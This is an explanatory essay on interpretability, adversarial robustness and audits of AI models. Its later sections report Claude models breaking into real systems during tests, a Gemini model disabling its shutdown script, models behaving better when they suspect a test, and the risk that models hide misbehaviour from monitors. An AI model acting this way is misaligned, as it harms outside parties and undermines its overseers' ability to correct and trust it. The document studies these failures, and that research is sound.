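Anthropic and OpenAI write that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". This is largely true of AES, because no proof ties its security to a specific mathematical problem. Public-key schemes often have such a proof, but trust in them then depends on the underlying problem withstanding attack. In September, Pimpale (2026) warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that public-key encryption "depends on shaky math assumptions".

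Understanding an encryption algorithm still helps a great deal in making it secure. Many people can attack a public design, and an exact definition of a break lets them agree on what each attempt showed. A security proof lets cryptographers concentrate on one mathematical problem instead of every detail of a scheme, although it doesn't establish whether someone will soon solve that problem.

An encryption algorithm's survival shows only that it has resisted the attackers who have tried so far. The undisclosed weaknesses lay in mathematics that was open to public study, but people missed them until AI models searched. The cryptographer Matthew Green observes in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that a working attack is easy to confirm, because anyone can check whether the code recovers the key. Subtler results are harder to confirm. Claude found its improved attack on weakened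 AES in about a week, but two researchers at Anthropic needed nearly a month to be confident it was correct. Green adds that even a computer-checked proof depends on whether people have stated the theorem properly.

Refuting an assumption also doesn't always break a cipher. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that many theorems about hard problems assume. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm behind the claim is no better than trying every possibility on any input that could fit in a computer's memory.

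*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that confidence in a system should rest on its ability to withstand scrutiny and to change when somebody finds a flaw. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the history of NIST's contests supports the point. Reviewers found the flaws in SIKE and HAWK before either became a standard. Replacing algorithms already in use is slower. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to new algorithms in the first half of 2027, while Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030.

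Failed attacks are also evidence that an algorithm is secure, if people hear about them. CIRG asks AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Such reporting may become harder. Soghoian, citing Reuters, writes that the NSA has already shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography, and wants security clearances and to see the findings first if the work continues. Outside cryptographers might then not learn that an algorithm had failed until the government told everyone to replace it, and might never learn which algorithms had resisted attack.

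## Simple models that are fully understood

Some machine-learning models are as transparent as PageRank. They have no secret key and are small enough for a person to follow the whole calculation. They show how well understanding a system protects it from misuse when almost nothing about it is hidden.

### A weighted sum

A linear classifier is about as simple as a classifier can be. The entire model consists of a set of fixed weights and a constant. To tell a handwritten 7 from a 3, it multiplies the brightness of each pixel by that pixel's weight, then adds the results and the constant together. If the total is above zero, the answer is 7, and otherwise it is 3.

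Suppose an attacker can change each pixel's brightness by at most ε, on a scale from 0 to 1. To make the model classify a 7 as a 3, the attacker lowers the brightness wherever the weight is positive and raises it wherever the weight is negative. Each change lowers the total by ε times the size of that pixel's weight. With n pixels and weights of average size m, the total falls by εmn. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has n = 784, so if m and ε are both 0.1, the total falls by 7.84.

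Logistic regression, a common kind of linear classifier, turns the total into a probability. A total of 3 means a 95% chance that the image shows a 7. After the attack the total is −4.84, which means a more than 99% chance that the image shows a 3. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by only about 0.28 if all the weights were equally large. The attack is 28 times as strong because every change moves the total in the same direction. Link farms work the same way, since each boosting page adds very little but all of them add it to one target.

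In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy tried this attack on a logistic regression model that distinguished 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of digits altered by the attack with ε at 0.25. No other attack within that limit does more damage to a linear model. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) reports nearly the same error rate with less overall distortion when the size of each pixel's change depends on its weight. As with link farms, the best attack depends on the attacker's constraints.

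Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that larger neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) objected that the changes to the digits are plainly visible, unlike the ones that fool large networks on photographs, and called the linear explanation "still incomplete". This objection concerns why large networks fail, and logistic regression still misclassifies altered digits that people can read.

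The owner of a linear classifier can calculate exactly how much change it withstands. In the example above, the sizes of the weights add up to 78.4, so an image with a total of 3 keeps its label as long as no pixel changes by more than 3 / 78.4, or about 0.038. An attacker can use the same calculation to find how large a change is needed to flip the label.

Knowing the limit does little to help the owner raise it. Halving every weight and the constant halves the effect of an attack, but it also halves every total, so the same attacks succeed. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a deep network can, in principle, keep its output steady around each training image and still tell the images apart, which a linear model cannot do. They trained one such network on attacked images, a technique called adversarial training, and its error rate under this attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The more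 opaque model was therefore easier to protect, at least against this attack.

Adversarial training remains part of plans for making AI models safe, but it has not solved the problem. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) calls it a fine starting point, but warns that a capable model may fool the system that checks its outputs for signs of catastrophe, and that some failures are too rare for random tests to find. Other researchers try to prove that no attack of a certain size can succeed.

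### Addition on a circle

Researchers also understand a few small neural networks almost completely. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer, a much smaller version of the kind of model behind chatbots. It adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracts 113 if the sum is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it only memorised them, but after about 10,000 passes through the examples it could add the other pairs too.

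The network adds numbers by turning them into angles, as on a clock face with 113 hours. It represents each number as the sine and cosine of an angle, then uses the standard formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum to get the position of the two angles added together. Passing the starting point of the circle has the effect of subtracting 113. For every possible answer, the network then calculates the cosine of the gap between that answer's angle and the angle of the sum. This cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only for the right answer, where there is no gap.

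On a single circle, the closest wrong answer would score 0.998, barely below the right answer's 1. The network uses five circles with different spacings, so a wrong answer that is close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the network. Its answers got clearly worse when they removed any one of the five circles' contributions to the output, and slightly better when they removed everything except those five contributions. Formulas based on a single circle accounted for more than 85% of the variation in 433 of the network's 512 neurons. Replacing those neurons with the formulas did not change the network's accuracy.

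*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extended the analysis to other mathematical operations, called the algorithm "completely understandable". But nobody had yet explained how the middle layer of neurons does its part. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained this for a related network that adds numbers from 0 to 58. Its neurons approximate the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, one per neuron. Yip and colleagues used this to prove a limit, valid for every input, on the error in the main part of the layer's calculation. The limit was 48% to 70%, depending on the circle, while the actual error was 3% to 5%.

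A computer can run the first network on all 12,769 possible input pairs and list every mistake, even if nobody knows how the network works. Nobody can therefore surprise its owner with an unexpected input, and this has little to do with understanding how the network uses circles. PageRank's owner can't make such a list, because someone can always add another page.

### Turning explanations into proofs

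An explanation can save work when there are too many inputs to check. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The four numbers can form about 16.8 million sequences, few enough for the researchers to run them all for comparison. The networks got 99.92% right on average.

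These networks give more weight to larger numbers and copy the ones with the most weight. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it. Gross and colleagues used this explanation to write computer-assisted proofs that a network's accuracy is at least a certain figure. Wherever the explanation left something out, they assumed the missing part would lower accuracy as much as possible. They tried 102 proof strategies, and the table shows the average results for four of them.

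| Method of proof | Operations needed | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Use part of the explanation to reduce the number of cases | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Use the whole explanation with a cruder way of adding up effects | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 34.9% |

The second method needs about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. It relies on a theorem about sequences that contain at most three different numbers. If a network gets the relevant sequences right, it must also get longer combinations of the same numbers right, so the method doesn't need to run those. The shorter proofs replace parts of the network with simpler approximations, which lowers the guaranteed accuracy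 much more. The guarantees were tighter when the approximations fitted the network better. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations for accuracy and simplicity.

The main obstacle is that small errors can add up. The parts of a network that an explanation leaves out can look like random noise, and their combined effect may be small in practice. But unless researchers can show why the errors cancel, a proof has to allow for all of them pushing the result in the same direction, as an attacker's changes to pixels do. In one calculation by Gross and colleagues, this made the bound on the error orders of magnitude larger than the error itself, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

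The same problem appears in larger models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to generate such proofs without writing each one by hand. It uses a crosscoder, which breaks down a model's activity across many layers into separate features. In tests on a language model that writes simple stories and has 33 million parameters (the numbers set in training), the method gave meaningful limits within a single layer but none for the whole model.

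### How soon explanation gets hard

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks released in January 2026, shows how quickly networks become hard to understand fully as they grow. One family finds the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The centre's researchers fully understand a 10-parameter network that handles two numbers, and "more-or-less" understand a 32-parameter network that handles three. They have failed to explain a 432-parameter network that handles ten and is right 95.3% of the time.

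The researchers worked out what some of the network's 16 neurons do. One, for example, keeps track of the largest number so far, excluding the latest one. Using such patterns, they built a larger network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But they could not match most of the original network's neurons to those in their own version, or explain why the original is as accurate as it is.

Their practical target is to estimate a network's accuracy from its parameters alone, at least as precisely as they could by running random examples with the same computation. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (August 2026), Hilton still described this as "surprisingly difficult" for networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters.

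The Alignment Research Center has had more success with untrained networks, whose parameters are random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with the known distribution of inputs and calculates how it changes from layer to layer, without running any examples. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes beat random sampling by a factor of more than 100. The centre's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that the method sometimes estimated the probability of a rare output to within 30%, even when the output was 100 times too rare for sampling to be of much use.

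According to *Competing with sampling*, the explanations that the centre hopes to find for trained networks could be as large and as incomprehensible as the networks themselves, so a program rather than a person would have to use them. *Returning to ARC* puts the chance that such explanations are practical to find at "still less than 50-50".

An explanation of one network may also not fit another that performs equally well. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 were right every time, but the smallest group of neurons that carried the answer had two neurons in 10 networks, three in 19 and four in one. The researchers also worked out how many experiments it takes to confirm a claim about a network's mechanism, and confirmed 220 of 223 such claims in language models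 with up to 7.6 billion parameters. The confirmed claims describe how a model produces an answer, and a model can produce a harmful answer through a well-understood mechanism.

### Average and worst-case inputs

A proof that a network gets at least 95.3% of random sequences right still allows it to fail on almost 790,000 of the 16.8 million sequences. That may be acceptable if nobody chooses the inputs, but an attacker can choose them and needs only one that fails. *Evaluating Explanations* describes the result of a compact proof as a worst-case bound, meaning that it allows for the worst that the unexplained parts of the network might do. The accuracy it bounds is still an average over inputs.

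Averages can help with rare failures if the explanation is good enough. *Competing with sampling* describes a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The combined chance is one in a billion billion, too small to measure by running random examples. But this estimate assumes random inputs, so it is little help in predicting whether someone who searches for inputs that meet all three conditions will succeed. To address this, the centre proposes looking for the kinds of input most likely to cause a catastrophe and training the model on those.

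| Method | Does it use an explanation of the model? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact limit for a linear classifier | Yes | Any change up to a set size, for one input at a time |
| Running every input | No | Every possible input |
| Yip and colleagues' limit | Yes | Every input, but only part of one layer's calculation |
| Compact proof | Yes | Average accuracy on random inputs |
| Estimate from a network's parameters | Yes, though perhaps not one a person could follow | Average output on random inputs, with no guarantee for any particular network |
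| Robustness certificate | No | Any change up to a set size, for one input at a time |

A robustness certificate gives a larger network the kind of guarantee that is easy to calculate for a linear classifier. In one common method, a program replaces each pixel with the range of values an attacker could give it, then calculates, layer by layer, the range of values each neuron could take. If the lowest possible score for the right answer is still above the highest possible score for every other answer, no change within those pixel ranges can alter the result. The method doesn't require understanding what any neuron represents. Gross and colleagues note that most earlier verification work took this general approach, using only a network's architecture to prove that it is robust around particular inputs.

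The ranges tend to widen with every layer, because the program allows for combinations of extreme values that could never occur together. As a result, it may fail to certify a network that is safe. Another method, randomised smoothing, needs only the network's outputs. It adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the network's most common answer. A theorem guarantees, with high statistical confidence, that this answer will stay the same for any change to the image up to a certain size, which grows with the size of the majority. The guarantee applies only to the vote, so the network on its own may still be easy to fool.

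Researchers often describe a mechanism after watching a model process a single input. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents a method for proving that certain patterns, such as which words a part of the model gives most weight to, persist for every input within a set distance of the original. This makes an explanation harder to overturn with a small change to the input, but the proof applies only within that distance.

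Attackers can go beyond the limits that a certificate assumes. A certificate for small changes in brightness does not apply to a digit that someone has rotated or partly covered. The upper bound that Bianchini and colleagues proved for PageRank has the same weakness, since spammers can raise it by adding pages.

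## What inspecting large models has found and missed

The small network that adds numbers on a circle has 512 neurons. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family has about 1.3 million, and nobody has explained a model of that size nearly as completely. Researchers instead look for parts of large models that they can interpret, and try to use what they find to catch bad behaviour that ordinary testing misses.

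### Neurons with several jobs

The most direct approach is to study one neuron at a time. For each token (a word or part of a word), a neuron outputs a single number. Researchers collect the passages that produce the largest numbers and look for what those passages have in common.

Early attempts to interpret individual neurons often failed. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. As Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Anthropic researchers scored the neurons of a small language model from 0 to 14 in 2023. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about what it did. The same year, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

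Many researchers blamed superposition. According to this theory, a network with more concepts to represent than neurons encodes each concept as a pattern across many neurons. These patterns overlap, so the same neuron helps encode several unrelated concepts.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to pull these patterns apart. The model's activity at a given point is a list of numbers, x, which the autoencoder rewrites as a sum:

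x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is a fixed pattern, called a feature, and the matching f is its strength in x. There can be more than 100,000 features. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing x closely and penalises it for using many features at once, so almost all the f's are zero for any one token. Researchers hope each feature will stand for a single concept.

It is hard to check whether this has worked, because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by making artificial data from features they had chosen. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Real models may be easier or harder than the artificial data, but the result shows that an autoencoder can miss most of the features even when a correct answer exists.

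In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting prompts from users who wanted to do harm to see how well the method worked. The prompts were given to Gemma 2 9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters. Some of the harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, wording designed to get round a model's safeguards. Some of the harmless ones looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The detectors learned from 4,046 examples, and the hardest test used 3,850 others with jailbreaks and disguises that had not appeared in training.

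The competing method was a linear probe, a linear classifier applied to the model's internal activity. Smith and colleagues measured how often a detector gave a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. The linear probe's rate was 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on new ones.

In tests by Smith and colleagues, a detector built from about 20 autoencoder features handled familiar prompts well but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on new ones. The researchers had expected the autoencoders to do better on new prompts, since a detector built from a few clear concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples. A detector that used a single feature could not fit even the training examples. Adapting the autoencoders to chat data closed only about half the gap with the linear probe.

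This is partly because the autoencoder loses information when it rewrites the model's activity. A linear probe that read the rewritten version scored about 0.05 lower on new prompts, so it would rank roughly one pair in 20 wrongly instead of one in 1,000. Smith and colleagues also considered that "harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder might not isolate it.

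The autoencoders did help expose one flaw in the data. An early version of the detector relied heavily on a feature for question marks, which led the researchers to notice that only the harmless examples contained questions. Cleaning the data also benefited the linear probe, so the comparison slightly understates what the autoencoders contributed. However, Kantamneni and Engels (2025) found that simpler methods could uncover such accidental patterns about as well, and found no consistent advantage for autoencoders in detection. Smith and colleagues mention one exception, a slight advantage for autoencoders in detecting biological misuse.

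A linear probe needs labelled examples, so people can only use it to look for something they have already thought of. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that sparse autoencoders do worse than simpler methods at detecting or changing a known concept, but are good at suggesting unexpected explanations.

### A second look at neurons

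Researchers turned to autoencoders because neurons seemed unreadable, but several groups now doubt that neurons are unreadable. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as an autoencoder's features. Researchers may therefore be able to trace how a model reached an answer without an autoencoder.

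Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, goes further, arguing that superposition was mostly a misreading. In this account, a neuron first detects one thing and then comes to detect related things. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end of this process might think the neuron responded to unrelated things.

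Cammarata's best-known figure comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters. Its neurons can output positive or negative numbers, and the audits examined each sign, called a pole, separately. Roughly 90% of poles had one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

These percentages depend on what counts as one job. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Setting the threshold low enough to count those weak responses gives it several jobs instead of one. Cammarata acknowledges this and treats the number as a rough guide. The rise from 1.7% in 2023 also reflects better tools and different models, so it doesn't measure how much any one network has changed.

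A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested neurons more formally, but on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' outputs to zero for every token raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron's role. Given only that description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy.

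Random text is an easy comparison because a description that mentions Colorado will separate passages about Colorado from almost everything else, even if it leaves out something the neuron does occasionally. Tigges and colleagues found a Colorado neuron with a rare second role involving tornadoes. The 2.9% is also an average over ordinary text, so it could hide a large effect on a rare kind of input. In the forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the conclusions rest on, and proposes tests on jailbreaks, nonsense and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, because interpretability is most useful where a model might do something unexpected.

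In a reply from another group, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number of neurons kept still rose, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest.

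| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

This study counts neurons without interpreting them, so it does not test Cammarata's 90% figure, but it shows how much work remains even if Cammarata is right. If 3% of the neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model had no explanation, someone following a 500-token answer would encounter about 4.3 million unexplained neuron outputs, and would still have to work out how the explained ones combine. This is only an illustration, since the two figures come from different models.

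In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, fires in passages on two seemingly unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the authorship of the fourth Gospel, and adds the name "John" in both. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

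The 1% is a share of occasions, whereas Cammarata's 90% is a share of neuron poles. A neuron that adds one concept on one occasion and an unrelated concept on another would pass Shone and Dunlap's test every time. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. Reading one neuron is therefore seldom enough to explain a fact.

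In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried using neurons for safety. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which resembles the result for autoencoders. The method revealed more when applied to "unlearning", training that is supposed to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead. Someone who tested the model only by asking it questions could have taken its wrong answers as evidence that the knowledge was gone.

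### The auditing game

An audit is a structured search for hidden or unwanted behaviour in a model. To test whether audits work, researchers need a model with a known fault that they keep secret from the auditors. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built one in 2025 and had four teams investigate it.

The planted objective was to please reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues first trained the model on invented documents about mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher marks to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these mistakes. The model also exploited mistakes described in the documents that it had never been rewarded for exploiting, which suggested that it had learned the general objective.

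The four teams did not know the objective or how the model had been trained. The three that could inspect the model's internals and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not find it.

The successful teams had the training data as well as access to the model's internals, so their success doesn't show that the internals made the difference. Between them, they used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to provoke the behaviour. In a later comparison, semantic search was a good substitute for autoencoders. It finds documents by meaning and needs no access to a model's internals. Only one team had restricted access, so its failure could also have been partly bad luck.

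The game also gave the auditors an advantage they might not have in practice. Marks and colleagues had planted the objective using documents that described it, so anyone who found those documents had most of the answer. An objective that emerged by accident might not be described in any document. Even so, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes such games as a good test of interpretability, because a team either finds the hidden goal or does not.

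Shone and Dunlap examined neurons in similar models with planted faults, including backdoors, which make a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. They compared each neuron in the altered model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. The comparison requires a copy of the model from before the fault appeared.

### Tests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised

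In 2025 Anthropic examined the internals of a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, before releasing it. In Anthropic's existing tests, which put models in situations where they might misbehave, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests, so the result might have been weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

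Anthropic could have tried to write more realistic tests, but that is difficult when the model is good at spotting them. Jack Lindsey's interpretability team changed the model's internal activity instead. As Nanda describes the method, they took two prompts, one telling the model that it was in a test and the other that it was talking to a real user. They recorded the model's activity for each and subtracted one from the other:

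v = activity for "test" − activity for "real user"

The difference, v, is called a steering vector. Subtracting it from the model's activity while the tests ran made the model less likely to treat them as tests, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8%.

The tests are designed to provoke misbehaviour, so the 8% is not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. Google DeepMind says the steering only partly solved the problem, so the rate might have been higher if the model had not recognised the tests at all. Subtracting a vector can also have side effects, and Google DeepMind considers it a core difficulty to show that a change in behaviour comes from removing the recognition. Still, the experiment gave Anthropic good reason not to take the 0% at face value.

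The test score was only a proxy for good behaviour, so its improvement didn't show whether the behaviour had improved. Anthropic found the problem while understanding very little about how the model works. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers had spent years on, did no better than a vector from one pair of prompts.

### Investigating real incidents

By the summer of 2026, investigators had real misconduct by AI models to explain. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, after an outside company's set-up error had left the models connected to the internet. In a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had internet access by design and took a series of unauthorised actions. In all these cases, the testers had deliberately switched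 off the models' cybersecurity safeguards.

A record of what a model did does not show why it did it. In the incidents that Anthropic reported, the models had been told that they were in a simulation. A model that believed this would have been mistaken about where it was, while one that noticed signs of a real system and carried on would have a worse fault, and the two faults need different remedies. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that investigations of such incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its situation drove its decisions. Lindsey's team has therefore put a lot of work into these investigations.

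Anthropic's September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt at concealment. In August the company had already named two underlying problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The investigators could also draw on the models' actions and written reasoning, so these conclusions cannot be credited to internal evidence alone.

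Experiments that don't look inside the model can answer some of the same questions. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, the UK AI Security Institute reported replaying its own incident and telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The rate of attacks did not fall, which is evidence against the idea that the model attacked only because it thought nobody could be hurt. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. As with Sonnet 4.5, it is therefore unclear whether they behaved better because they suspected a test, and internal evidence can help resolve this.

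Google DeepMind studied an easier case, in which a Gemini model sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The researchers didn't need to look inside the model, because they could read its written reasoning, from which they concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that shutting down took priority, the model always complied.

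Outsiders cannot repeat Anthropic's internal analysis because the company doesn't publish its models' parameters. In August, it said it planned to work with METR, which evaluates AI models, on an independent review.

### Two laboratories change direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had stopped aiming for a complete explanation of neural networks. It now chooses problems that matter for safety, tries the simplest methods first and judges them by whether they work.

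The team was disappointed with its own and others' progress towards complete explanations. Sparse autoencoders still reproduced a model's activity with substantial errors, which showed no sign of going away. When researchers switch off part of a network to see what it does, other parts may compensate and hide the effect. Most existing techniques also worked poorly on the behaviour that now mattered most, such as long chains of reasoning by models that use tools.

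The other reason was how the team measured success. For much of 2024 it tried to make autoencoders reproduce a model's activity more accurately with fewer features. The numbers improved, but nobody knew how much a given improvement mattered. The team learned much more once it tested the autoencoders on practical tasks, where they did worse than linear probes.

Google DeepMind warns that Goodhart's law applies to practical tasks too, because they are also proxies. In its example, a lie detector that responds only when a model openly states an intention to lie could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss a model that deceives strategically. The team also accepts that undirected research may produce bigger breakthroughs, though its members disagree about how much of it the field should do. The team considers complete explanation one bet among several and does not want everyone to abandon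 it.

Anthropic's team described a similar change on 3 December 2026, a few weeks after the new papers on neurons. Lindsey writes that over the past year the team had moved from explaining whole models towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. The neuron results do not contradict this, since a person can know what most of a model's parts do and still be unable to say why the model acted as it did.

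The change also reflects a growing need to monitor models' internal reasoning. Developers watch for misbehaviour largely with black-box methods, reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, but these may become less informative if more of the reasoning happens internally. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

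Lindsey reports more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text. These tools are becoming the basis of white-box monitors that Anthropic already runs on deployed models, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. A fluent translation can be wrong, and researchers have no independent record of a model's thoughts to check it against. Any detector can also become less reliable when models are optimised against it.

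## Whether interpretability alone could make advanced models trustworthy

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic no longer make complete explanations of AI models their main goal. If researchers had such explanations, people would know as much about a model as mathematicians know about PageRank, but might still have reason not to trust it.

### What researchers hope for

*The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, is the best-known statement of the hope that interpretability could make advanced models trustworthy. Amodei wants a "brain scan" for AI models that would have a high chance of finding a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or to seek power. Developers would scan a model, treat the fault with more training, and scan again, much as doctors use MRI. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably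 detect most model problems" by 2027, though Amodei himself bet only that a dependable scan would exist within five to ten years.

Amodei also hoped interpretability would help against jailbreaks. People can discover a jailbreak only by trying it, so developers never know how many remain. If developers could see inside a model, Amodei wrote, they "might be able to systematically block all jailbreaks". Eighteen months later, Anthropic was still looking for jailbreaks by attacking its own systems. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company built an automated system to find ways past the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons requests. Anthropic wanted the system to match the combined results of the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for finding jailbreaks, and announced in October that it had met this goal. Anthropic can now search faster, but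 it still can't establish by searching that no jailbreaks remain.

In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to the Alignment Research Center as executive director in 2026, estimates a 20% to 30% chance that existing safety methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He worries that a model that seeks reward may respond to a penalty for bad behaviour by getting better at avoiding the penalty, and that a capable enough model could do this by hiding the behaviour from its developers. Detecting the problem would not be enough, because developers might have no training method that removes it.

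The centre therefore wants to use explanations to change training. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the intended steps. While a model trains, a program would detect new structure as it forms. That structure would improve a second program, which uses the model's parameters to estimate how often it would fail catastrophically on the inputs it is likely to meet. Developers would then train the model to lower this estimate. They could do so without first observing a catastrophic failure, whereas ordinary testing depends on failures appearing in a sample.

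Christiano gives the centre about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. Given that chance and some smaller benefits, Christiano expects its work over the next few years to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

Neither Amodei nor Christiano claims that interpretability alone would be enough. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) lists it as one of four defences against models that act against human wishes, along with better training, monitoring of models in use, and coordination across industry and society, including laws. Christiano calls the centre's approach a backup plan.

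Some researchers have held that interpretability is the only realistic way to make advanced AI reliably safe. Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, once believed this, and at first read Amodei's 2025 essay as saying that nothing else could reliably detect deception. He later withdrew that reading because the essay does not explicitly say so. Interpretability could be necessary without being sufficient, and the history of PageRank bears only on whether understanding is sufficient.

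### Proving that a model hides nothing

A deceptive model can give whatever answers its developers want. Amodei compares testing such a model by its behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists. Internal activity should be harder for the model to fake, so examining it seems the natural remedy.

Nanda no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a model is trustworthy. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that covers AI risk, he said the part of a model that researchers don't understand would always be large enough to contain deception. Besides its clearer mechanisms, a network contains countless small patterns and exceptions. Nobody knows whether understanding 90% of it, or even 99.99%, would be enough.

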